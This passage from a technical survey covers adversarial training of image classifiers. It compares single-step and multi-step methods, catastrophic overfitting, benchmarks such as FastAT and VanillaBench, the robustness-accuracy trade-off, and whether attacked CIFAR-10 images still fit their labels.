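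The 67.31% network used none of the three methods. It was trained with the TRADES loss, weight averaging, and crop and flip. It is smaller than a WRN-34-10, yet it scores 9.3 points higher than the best WRN-34-10 trained without extra images. This shows that more data and training time together can outweigh all the gains from weight perturbation, softened labels and augmentation, but not how those methods would rank if each were trained with 20 million images.

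A method's rank without additional data is a poor guide to its rank with additional data. Without it, a WRN-34-10 trained with helper-based adversarial training has 51.46% robust accuracy, lower than with TRADES. With additional real photographs, the same method and architecture score 62.83% on RobustBench, higher than any other WRN-34-10 listed there, though other settings may also differ between the two networks.

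Comparing the two increases, 4.96 and 6.58 points, also doesn't show how much method matters relative to scale, because they start from different accuracies and involve different architectures and very different amounts of computation. Each endpoint is also a single network that its developers chose to submit.

### An experiment that would settle the ranking

For a fair test, researchers would train one architecture with each of the eight on/off combinations of AWP, self-adaptive training and one augmentation such as IDBH. They would keep the loss, ε, optimizer, weight decay and training length the same, and tune each combination equally using held-out images. Weight averaging would need no separate runs, because the averaged copy doesn't affect training and researchers can evaluate both sets of weights.

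Each combination should be tested with and without a million synthetic images, since the benefits may disappear when data is plentiful. Five runs per combination would be enough to detect small differences. If runs vary as much as those of Wang and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 0.12 × √(2/5), or about 0.08 points.

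This adds up to 80 runs, and each should last 400 epochs to give augmentation time to work. At the speed Addepalli and colleagues measured for TRADES with AWP, one run would take about 181 hours on an RTX 3090. The experiment would need about 14,500 GPU-hours, or 19 days on 32 of these cards, plus tuning. Repeating it on a ResNet-18 would take much less compute and would test whether the ranking depends on network size.

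The combinations would also show how much the methods' gains overlap. Suppose AWP alone added 2 points and augmentation alone added 3. A joint gain of 5 points would mean that they fix different weaknesses, while a joint gain of 3 would mean that AWP adds nothing to augmentation.

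## Can single-step training match multi-step training?

Most of the computing time in multi-step adversarial training goes into generating the attacks. An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. With ten-step PGD, it takes eleven of each, as Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) count in *SORA*. With FGSM, a single-step attack, it takes two of each. If FGSM training gave the same robustness as PGD training, adversarial training would need less than a fifth of the passes.

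Plain FGSM always moves each pixel value by the full ε, and training on it had given no robustness to stronger attacks when ε was large. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter made the method usable by starting the attack from a random point. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, write the resulting change as

$$\delta = \Pi\Big(\eta + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\eta,\, y)\big)\Big),$$

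where η is a random amount between −ε and ε for each value, and Π cuts the total back to the allowed range. Suppose a color value of 100 starts at 103. If the gradient points up, the step leads to 111, which Π cuts to 108. If it points down, the value ends at 95. Plain FGSM could only produce 108 or 92. The random start makes the changes more varied and also smaller, averaging 6 color steps instead of 8.

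### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can still fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero, often within one epoch, while accuracy under FGSM rises. The table shows results for WRN-28-10 networks that Teymourian and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10.

| Training attack | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
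| FGSM | 86.07% | 78.82% | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 84.12% | 92.10% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Ten-step PGD | 83.34% | 57.04% | 51.89% | 47.17% |

The second network labels FGSM images correctly more often than unaltered ones. Teymourian and colleagues also attacked a collapsed network with FGSM changes of different sizes. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, which suggests that it had learned to resist little other than changes of roughly the size used in training.

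Catastrophic overfitting differs from robust overfitting, in which a gap between robustness on training and test images develops over many epochs. Robust overfitting also affects multi-step training. Networks that have collapsed through catastrophic overfitting still resist FGSM on test images, but not multi-step attacks. Preventing the collapse doesn't prevent the slower decline. Mehouachi and Jabari trained a WRN-28-10 for 200 epochs with a single-step method that never collapsed, and the network's robustness still declined gradually. Lin (2025) nevertheless argues in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* that both problems come from memorizing particular training patterns, and uses weight perturbation, the idea behind AWP, to prevent the collapse.

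In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, a 2026 study, Chao Pan trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM and saved its weights and their running average every 100 batches, or about a quarter of an epoch. Robust accuracy collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. From one checkpoint to the next, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. With the averaged weights, PGD accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

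Over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions, which is 1 when they agree, fell from 0.79 to 0.32. Images that the network had classified by narrow margins tended to fail first. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found evidence that such images contribute to collapse. They split each batch into four groups by the network's confidence and doubled ε to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training remained stable when ε was doubled for the most confident group, but became prone to collapse when it was doubled for low-confidence images.

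Pan attributes the collapse to weight drift, which gradient descent barely corrects because the training loss is nearly the same at the averaged weights and the collapsed ones. Pan's argument for why the average resists the drift is weaker. Pan treats the drift as a random walk whose steps cancel when averaged, but weight averaging averages the positions, and the average position of a random walk also drifts. The average also includes weights from about the last 2,000 updates, or five epochs, so some delay in its collapse is expected. In 4 of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs, the average also collapsed, 6 to 24 epochs later. In the other 7, it had not collapsed by the end of training.

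### The FastAT Benchmark

Researchers have proposed many ways to prevent the collapse, but their published scores are hard to compare. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, attribute this to differences in architecture and training settings, and to the use of synthetic images. Their benchmark, released in April 2026, removes all three. It bans external and synthetic data, so that any gain must come from the training algorithm, and it reimplements 21 methods in one codebase.

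Every CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs with stochastic gradient descent, using batches of 128 images and a weight decay of 0.0005. The learning rate rises to 0.1 and then falls. Training also uses crop-and-flip augmentation, weight averaging, and strong label smoothing. The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images and averages three runs.

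| Method | Main idea | Clean | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | Multi-step baseline | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 |
| NuAT | Keep clean and attacked outputs close | 80.98% | 50.10% | 49 |
| LIET | Remove label information | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 |
| FGSM-PGI | Start from earlier gradients | 79.72% | 49.89% | 44 |
| FGSM-FUAP | Start from a change that works on many images | 80.64% | 49.73% | 49 |
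| FGSM-CUAP | Variant of FGSM-FUAP | 80.76% | 49.55% | 45 |
| FGSM-UAP | Variant of FGSM-FUAP | 80.61% | 49.44% | 43 |
| GAT | Guide the attack and smooth the loss | 85.10% | 49.15% | 48 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | Random start, smoother convergence | 80.54% | 48.64% | 30 |
| FGSM-PCO | Two-level optimization | 84.69% | 48.52% | 50 |
| GradAlign | Align gradients at nearby points | 79.39% | 47.99% | 94 |
| N-FGSM | Larger random start | 78.59% | 47.77% | 32 |
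| N-AAER | N-FGSM with a penalty on abnormal examples | 77.67% | 47.38% | 31 |
| ZeroGrad | Ignore tiny gradient entries | 75.85% | 45.94% | 32 |
| FGSM-MEP-CS | Reuse earlier changes, smoother convergence | 83.55% | 45.35% | 36 |
| Free-AT | Replay batches and reuse gradients | 75.20% | 44.34% | 33 |
| PGD | Multi-step baseline | 85.35% | 44.33% | 116 |
| FGSM-RS | Random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 32 |
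| SSAT | Adjust the step size | 84.80% | 38.33% | 35 |
| FGSM | Plain single step | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 |
| ELLE | Keep the loss locally linear | 77.78% | 32.46% | 49 |

No single-step method beats PGD with weight averaging on CIFAR-10, but NuAT comes within 0.4 points of it and takes 42% as long. Pan and Yao conclude that single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but this depends on the baseline. Most single-step methods beat the plain PGD entry, which scores 6.2 points lower than the averaged version. (Pan and Yao state that every method used weight averaging, which is hard to reconcile with having two PGD entries.) The averaged version is the fairer baseline because its score is close to the 49.9% that Wu, Wang and Chen measured for PGD training with averaged weights.

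The order changes on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, NuAT falls to 14.4%, while LIET reaches 26.6%, just below the averaged PGD network's 26.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, LIET slightly outperforms the averaged PGD network, 19.9% to 19.8%. Some averages also include runs that collapsed. ELLE's standard deviation across its three CIFAR-10 runs is 25 points, so its mean is a poor guide to a typical run.

PGD again overstates the robustness of some methods. LIET beats the averaged PGD network by 1.8 points under fifty-step PGD but trails it by 0.5 points under AutoAttack. Zhao and colleagues' single-step method gives low-confidence images a smaller ε. They report that it scores 60.4% under ten-step PGD, compared with 56.4% for LAS-AWP, a ten-step method. Under AutoAttack, however, it scores 48.1% and LAS-AWP scores 49.5%.

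### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's remedy for weight drift uses the running average of the weights as a backup. After each epoch, the method measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on the held-out images. If accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best value, training resumes from the averaged weights. The threshold lies between the largest dip in healthy runs, 6.5 points, and the smallest initial drop in runs that collapsed, 9.6 points.

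The guard is added to a single-step method that, like NuAT, penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. The table compares the guarded method with two entries from the benchmark, using the same architectures and protocol. CR is the benchmark's second attack suite.

| Method | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, CR | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
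| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 50.51% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 49.93% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Guarded single-step method | 50.45% | 50.44% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

On CIFAR-10, the guarded method is within 0.1 points of multi-step training under both suites, and a run takes about half as long (1.05 hours instead of 2). Its clean accuracy is lower, at 79.7% compared with 82.4%.

The evidence for the guard itself is weaker than it looks from the scores. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5% under AutoAttack without the guard, and none of the four runs with it collapsed, but it intervened in only one of them. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are also compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The best evidence is a paired test on the run where the guard intervened. That run finished at 50.6% with a threshold of 8 points, but at 7.9% with a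 threshold of 10 points, which delayed the reset by one epoch.

The guard was never triggered on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, so those scores come from the underlying method alone. The method needed new settings for these datasets, because the CIFAR-10 settings gave only 11.2% on CIFAR-100. Pan tried more than ten settings on CIFAR-100 and reports AutoAttack accuracy for each, so the 0.25-point lead over PGD may partly come from choosing the best setting.

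### Larger ε, larger networks and other datasets

Pan tested the guard only at ε = 8/255 and on networks of about the size of a ResNet-18. Other single-step methods have been tested under harder conditions. Mehouachi and Jabari trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at several values of ε and measured accuracy under AutoAttack at the ε used in training.

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
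| FGSM | 61.58% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 54.85% | 35.77% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 59.81% | 41.65% | 30.17% | 22.50% |
| ℓp-FGSM | 62.12% | 42.43% | 32.13% | 25.89% |

ℓp-FGSM is their own method. They argue that the collapse occurs when the gradient $g$ is concentrated in a few of the $d$ pixel values. FGSM still moves every value by ε, so its direction has little to do with the gradient's. The cosine similarity between the two is

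$$\frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2},$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries and $\|g\|_2$ the Euclidean length. It equals 1 if all entries have the same size. If only 31 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 entries are nonzero, and those are equal, it is about 0.1. ℓp-FGSM therefore takes smaller steps where the gradient is small, and more so when the gradient is concentrated. It survives at 16/255, but there was no multi-step network in this AutoAttack comparison, so the cost in robustness is unknown.

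Teymourian and colleagues did include ten-step PGD when they compared methods across networks and datasets at 8/255. PathMNIST and TissueMNIST are medical datasets.

| Dataset and network | Best single-step method | AutoAttack | Ten-step PGD | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | NuAT | 45.90% | 46.15% | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | AAER | 45.27% | 47.17% | 1.90 |
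| CIFAR-100, PreAct ResNet-18 | NuAT | 22.13% | 22.88% | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | SORA | 23.77% | 25.20% | 1.43 |
| TissueMNIST, PreAct ResNet-18 | N-FGSM and AAER | 48.15% | 48.56% | 0.41 |
| PathMNIST, PreAct ResNet-18 | SORA | 35.54% | 50.70% | 15.16 |

The gap between single-step and multi-step training is wider on the larger network for both CIFAR datasets, and single-step training falls far short on PathMNIST. Even these figures overstate how well single-step training works in practice, because each row uses whichever of about a dozen methods did best, while a practitioner has to choose one in advance. NuAT, the best method on the small CIFAR-10 network, scored 7.1% on the WRN-28-10.

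SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, is less sensitive to this choice. It tracks how much the gradient changes between the start and end of the attack, using a running score $v$ that is 1 if the gradient stays the same. Each pixel value gets a random step of at most 0.02/(1 − $v$), capped at 16/255. The limit is about 5/255 at $v$ = 0 and about 10/255 at $v$ = 0.5. With the same settings, SORA avoided collapse on every dataset and convolutional network tested, though it still trailed ten-step PGD.

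Adding a second attack step isn't always enough to match multi-step training. Two-step PGD scored 42.7% on the WRN-28-10, lower than the best single-step methods. But Addepalli and colleagues came within half a point of ten-step training on a WRN-34-10 by combining two attack steps with AWP and an ε that grew during training.

### Synthetic data

None of these experiments used synthetic images, which produced the largest gains in robust accuracy. More images might not prevent the collapse, because the model fails against other attacks rather than on new images.

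The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how well single-step training would have to work at that scale. A single-step attack would reduce the computation in a TRADES step from the equivalent of 27 forward passes to about 9, leaving three times as much computation for a larger network and more images. For a network like the 70.69% WRN-70-16, the formula predicts that this would add about 1.6 points of robust accuracy. Single-step training would therefore beat multi-step training only if the weaker attack lost less than 1.6 points, and on the WRN-28-10 without synthetic images it lost 1.9.

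## Must robustness cost accuracy on ordinary images?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The network trained by Mądry and colleagues lost about eight percentage points. Researchers disagree about whether the loss comes from the training methods or from the images themselves, in which case no amount of data or computation would remove it.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

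Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed data on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one reliable feature, which equals the class 95% of the time and the opposite class otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean η for class +1 or −η for class −1.

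Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and η is $3/\sqrt{d}$ = 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is almost always right. But an attacker who can change every feature by ε = 2η = 0.06 can move that mean to −0.03. A change of 0.06 can't flip the sign of the reliable feature, which is always 1 or −1.

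| Classifier relies on | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| The reliable feature | 95% | 95% |

Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't help. Among 10,000 unattacked inputs, about 500 have a misleading reliable feature. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can make only 100 errors, so it must side with the weak features on at least 400 of those 500, or 80%. An attacked input whose reliable feature is correct looks exactly the same to the classifier, because its reliable feature points one way and its weak features the other. The classifier sides with the weak features on 80% of these inputs too, and now they are wrong. Its robust accuracy is at most 20% of 95%, or 19%. In general, if the reliable feature is right with probability $p$, clean accuracy of $1-\delta$ limits robust accuracy to

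$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

More training data would not change this, because the limit comes from the data distribution. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to weakly informative features, while adversarial training gave none to features whose informativeness fell below a threshold.

The example explains a loss of about five points of clean accuracy, but not why robust accuracy is so low. In the example, a classifier that uses only the reliable feature keeps 95% accuracy under attack, while the network of Mądry and colleagues keeps 44%.

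### Image classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images don't force this choice. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distance was 0.212, or 54 of the 255 color steps, while the usual attack changes each color value by at most 8 steps.

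They then proved that a perfect classifier exists whenever classes are far enough apart. This classifier measures the distance from an input to every possible image of each class and picks the nearest class. An attacked cat image is at most 8 steps from a real cat image. If the classes are 54 steps apart, the attacked image is at least 46 steps from any image of another class, so the classifier still labels it "cat".

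Yang and colleagues point out that the data of Tsipras and colleagues lack this separation, because normal distributions have no limits and inputs from opposite classes can be arbitrarily close. They are right about the full distribution, but the lack of separation wouldn't show in a sample. Among 50,000 inputs drawn from the example above, every pair from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one weak feature, while ε is 0.06. Such a sample would pass the separation test more easily than CIFAR-10 does, yet no classifier could be both accurate and robust on new inputs. The distances measured on CIFAR-10 therefore can't show whether robustness must reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns all possible images, while their measurements cover only those in the datasets.

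A network may be unable to learn a perfect classifier even if one exists. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that, for some well-separated data, the network size needed for robustness on new inputs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions along which the data really vary. A far smaller network can fit the training set robustly.

Others dispute that the classes are separated. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, estimate how much the classes overlap and conclude that provable robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 67.49%. The best method had reached 62.84% in 2023. Some networks score above 70% under AutoAttack. This doesn't contradict the limit, because AutoAttack runs only four attacks and can't prove that no other attack would succeed.

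Yang and colleagues' training experiments support their view better than the distances do. Their adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images. An ordinary network scored 100% and 93.8%. Nearly all the lost accuracy was on new images, so the network had enough capacity to fit the data but generalized poorly. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and stresses the amount of training data.

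Yang and colleagues also tried dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's internal signals during training. With TRADES at β = 3 on SVHN, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy under ten-step PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both measures improved, the network trained without dropout had not reached any unavoidable trade-off. On CIFAR-10, dropout improved both measures with TRADES, but with plain PGD training it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

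### Limited data and the definition of robustness

If poor generalization causes the loss of accuracy, more data should reduce it. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) shows this on an artificial problem, where the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that robust self-training, the method Carmon and colleagues used, eliminates the trade-off in linear regression, because the pseudo-labels pull the robust model's predictions toward those of an ordinary model. On CIFAR-10, the method had lower clean and robust error than adversarial training at every training-set size tested, but this comparison doesn't show whether it matched ordinary training on clean images.

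In some experiments, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were very few training images, especially of handwritten digits. Ordinary training overtook it only as the dataset grew. Adversarial training can act like data augmentation when data is scarce, so adding images doesn't always reduce the loss of clean accuracy.

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) attributes the trade-off to the usual definition of robustness, which requires the same prediction for every allowed change to an image, even if the true class probabilities shift slightly. The paper replaces the KL divergence with a squared error. In the copy of RobustBench saved on 2 April 2026, its WRN-28-10 trained with a million synthetic images has 88.61% clean and 61.04% robust accuracy, compared with 87.33% and 60.73% for Rebuffi and colleagues'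 network with the same architecture and number of synthetic images. The gain is small, and the paper acknowledges that a trade-off remains when data is finite.

Part of the trade-off may come from the network's last layer. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* compares the usual last layer, which multiplies features by weights, with one that measures each image's distance from the center of every class. The usual layer responds more strongly to small changes in the features, which helps it distinguish similar classes but also helps an attacker.

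### Measuring the cost with VanillaBench

Papers on adversarial training usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 RobustBench models with several ordinary references. One is the best ordinary accuracy on the Papers with Code leaderboards, and another, the matched reference, is an ordinary network with the same or a related architecture.

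| Benchmark | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best, in points | Gap to matched | Gap to exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

About half of the matches, 94 of 184, use a related architecture because nobody has published a result for the exact one with ordinary training. For example, Bunzel uses a WRN-40-8 in place of the much larger WRN-70-16. This makes little difference on CIFAR-10, but one of the substitutes on CIFAR-100 seems to be an error. Bunzel puts a network with 75.13% clean accuracy 20.21 points below its match, which implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%, the WRN-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 13.96-point gap for exact matches is more trustworthy,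 although it covers only ten models.

These means also reflect the leaderboard's history more than how much accuracy robust models lose today, because they include old networks, failed defenses and a five-layer network built for provable robustness. That network's 44.73% clean accuracy alone adds 0.4 points to the mean gap on CIFAR-10. For the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models, the mean gap to the best ordinary model is 5.85 points. Bunzel ranks models by their uncorrected AutoAttack scores, which puts MeanSparse first, but this hardly affects the gap because MeanSparse barely changes clean accuracy.

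The choice of reference matters more. The table compares four references for one network, the WRN-28-10 with 92.44% clean accuracy that Wang and colleagues trained with 20 million synthetic images. The last reference comes from RobustBench's copy of 2 April 2026.

| Ordinary reference | Accuracy | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Best on Papers with Code | 99.50% | 7.06 |
| Median on Papers with Code | 98.90% | 6.46 |
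| WRN-28-10 used by VanillaBench | 96.00% | 3.56 |
| WRN-28-10 on RobustBench | 94.78% | 2.34 |

The larger gap is the relevant one for someone choosing a classifier to deploy, who could use the 99.5% model instead. But it overstates how much accuracy adversarial training itself loses, because the best ordinary models have better architectures and often far more training data. Bunzel also gives reference accuracies that exclude models trained on extra data, but they match the unfiltered ones on every benchmark. The filter probably misses some of these models, because the ImageNet reference is still 91.0%, the score of CoCa, which was trained on a huge collection of images and text. The matched gap may understate the loss, since an ordinary WRN-28-10 trained on the same 20 million synthetic images might score above 96%.

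### Mixing a robust and an ordinary network

Some researchers combine two networks instead of making one good at both tasks. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) averages the class probabilities of an ordinary network and a robust one, with a weight α of at least one half on the robust network. The method relies on the tendency of robust networks to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack.

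In an invented example, α is 0.8 and the ordinary network assigns probability 1 to a single class. On a clean photograph of a cat, the robust network gives "dog" 0.40 and "cat" 0.35, but the ordinary network chooses "cat". The mixture therefore gives "cat" 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.48 and "dog" 0.32. On an attacked photograph of a cat, the ordinary network chooses "dog", but the robust network gives "cat" 0.70 and "dog" 0.20. The mixture gives "cat" 0.56 and "dog" 0.36, so it is right both times. The mixture always chooses the robust network's top class when that class leads every other by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is 0.25 here.

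MixedNUTS widens the difference in confidence by transforming the robust network's logits. It rescales them, pushes small values toward zero and raises the result to a power, which shrinks small gaps between the top classes and widens large ones. The transformation has three adjustable numbers, and neither network needs further training. In the next table, the mixtures were tested against a version of AutoAttack adapted to them.

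| Dataset | Clean, robust network | Clean, mixture | Clean, ordinary network | AutoAttack, robust network | AutoAttack, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27% | 95.19% | 98.50% | 71.07% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 83.08% | 91.38% | 42.67% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% | 81.48% | 86.18% | 59.56% | 58.50% |

On CIFAR-10, the mixture correctly classifies 192 more clean test images and 136 fewer attacked ones. It closes about half of the gap in clean accuracy between the two networks on CIFAR-100, and just over a third of the gap on the other datasets.

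The mixture also needs more memory and computation. On CIFAR-10, it has 499.5 million parameters instead of 267.2 million and takes 25% more computation per image. On ImageNet, the computation doubles. The mixture needs a strong ordinary network too, and Bai and colleagues used ones trained on extra data.

Mixtures are also harder to test. When a model gives its whole vote to one class, the vote has no useful gradient, so Bai and colleagues attacked the mixture through a smooth approximation. Their attack on the CIFAR-100 mixture also had to bypass the logit transformation; without that step, robust accuracy appeared to be 42.97% instead of 41.80%. An earlier mixture, adaptive smoothing, has slightly higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (95.23%), but it is the RobustBench entry that lost a full percentage point of robust accuracy when Xie and colleagues combined 17 attacks.

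### How far data and scale have closed the gap

On CIFAR-10, better synthetic images and longer training have closed most of the gap in accuracy on ordinary images between adversarially trained networks and an ordinary network of the same architecture. The table compares adversarially trained WRN-28-10 networks with the ordinary WRN-28-10 on RobustBench, which has an accuracy of 94.78%. The first row comes from Rebuffi and colleagues, and the others come from the copy of RobustBench saved on 2 April 2026.

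| Training images | Clean | Robust | Clean gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only, with CutMix | 86.09% | 57.50% | 8.69 |
| 500,000 extra photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% | 5.09 |
| 100 million DDPM images | 87.50% | 63.38% | 7.28 |
| 20 million EDM images | 92.44% | 67.31% | 2.34 |

Clean and robust accuracy are both highest in the last row, so much of the earlier loss was avoidable. The number of images alone doesn't explain the improvement, since 100 million images from the older generator left a gap of more than seven points. The largest vision transformer of Wu, Song and colleagues did better still, with 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy. This single network beats MixedNUTS on both measures, although its clean accuracy is still 3.7 points below that of the best ordinary model.

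The gap remains much wider on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, the WRN-70-16 that Wang and colleagues trained with synthetic images has 75.22% clean accuracy, 5.5 points below an ordinary WRN-28-10 and 21 points below the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, robust models were on average 25 points behind the best ordinary model in 2019 and still 14 points behind in 2024, according to Bunzel's yearly figures.

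Despite progress, raising clean accuracy within a given training method can still lower robust accuracy. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains one network on a mix of clean images and attacks of different sizes. Raising the share of clean images increased a WRN-28-10's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.19% to 94.56%, but reduced its accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 48.27% to 46.63%. A ResNet-18 improved on both measures with the same change, so the trade-off depends on the network and its settings. In October 2026, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still described the trade-off as hard to handle.

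## Does a high benchmark score mean a robust classifier?

Most comparisons of training methods use one test, AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 images with pixel changes of at most 8/255. For most networks, it reliably measures accuracy in this setting. How much a high score means beyond this test depends on whether the attacked images still match their labels and how well the robustness carries over to other attacks and photographs.

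### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

Croce and colleagues took RobustBench's limits on image changes from earlier work, which chose them so that no allowed change should alter an image's true class. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this for their WRN-94-16, the network with 73.71% robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 assigned the attacked version of each of these images to one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. The three people then did the same for the unaltered versions.

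GPT-4 labeled 1,160 of the attacked images correctly, or 44%, while the people averaged about 64%. The people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones, and each person did at least 21% worse.

The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four judges labeled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the judges chose the same wrong label as the network. One such image started as a horse and ended up looking like a dog. The other invalid images show no clear object.

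The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. If four judges guessed at random among ten classes, at least two would be right about 5% of the time, so a few unrecognizable images may have passed. But an image that only one judge recognized, with low confidence, counts as invalid.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how well people would do on the whole test set. They assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, and added the roughly 1,675 that the average person got right among the rest:

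$$\frac{7{,}371 + 1{,}675}{10{,}000} \approx 90.5\% .$$

The judges never saw those 7,371 images. If people classified only 95% of them correctly, the estimate would fall to about 87%. The researchers also point out that the attack targeted the network, not people. The 90% is therefore an estimate of how often the labeled class remains visible, and an attack designed to fool people might well lower it.

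The attack did not cause all of the human errors. The reported drop of 25% implies that people correctly labeled about 85% of the unaltered versions if the drop is relative, or 89% if it is in percentage points. They missed some 300 to 400 images without an attack, compared with about 950 with one, so the close match between the human estimate and the scaling law's ceiling of about 90% is less impressive than it looks.

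The test also had only three participants, all from the group that had predicted the ceiling. They knew the dataset well and knew the images had been attacked. The web page they used reported how often they were right and how often they agreed with the network. A panel of outsiders, shown attacked and unaltered images in random order, would give a more trustworthy number.

The evidence that invalid images exist is much stronger than the evidence for their exact number, because anyone can look at the image of the horse that became a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, who found that attacked images fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust.

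Dropping the 727 invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. Invalid images can therefore explain why no network will reach 100%, but not why this one does so much worse than people. The correction is hard to apply to a leaderboard, because AutoAttack makes different images for every network and people would have to judge each set.

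Invalid images may affect training too. In one example, the ten-step PGD attack used for training turned an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, which training would still have labeled "horse". Some researchers blame wrong labels like this for robust overfitting, but one image is little evidence of how common they are.

### Are changes of 8/255 too easy to detect?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) that the standard test is unrealistic because a simple detector can spot the attacked images. Their detector uses a Fourier transform to split an image into patterns ranging from coarse to fine, then passes the strength of each pattern to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. They attacked a normally trained WRN-28-10 and counted an attack as successful only if it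 fooled the network and escaped the detector.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fooled the network | Missed by the detector | Successful overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoAttack, 2/255 | 94.4% | 10.3% | 9.8% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 56.4% | 26.3% | 14.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.3% | 53.3% |

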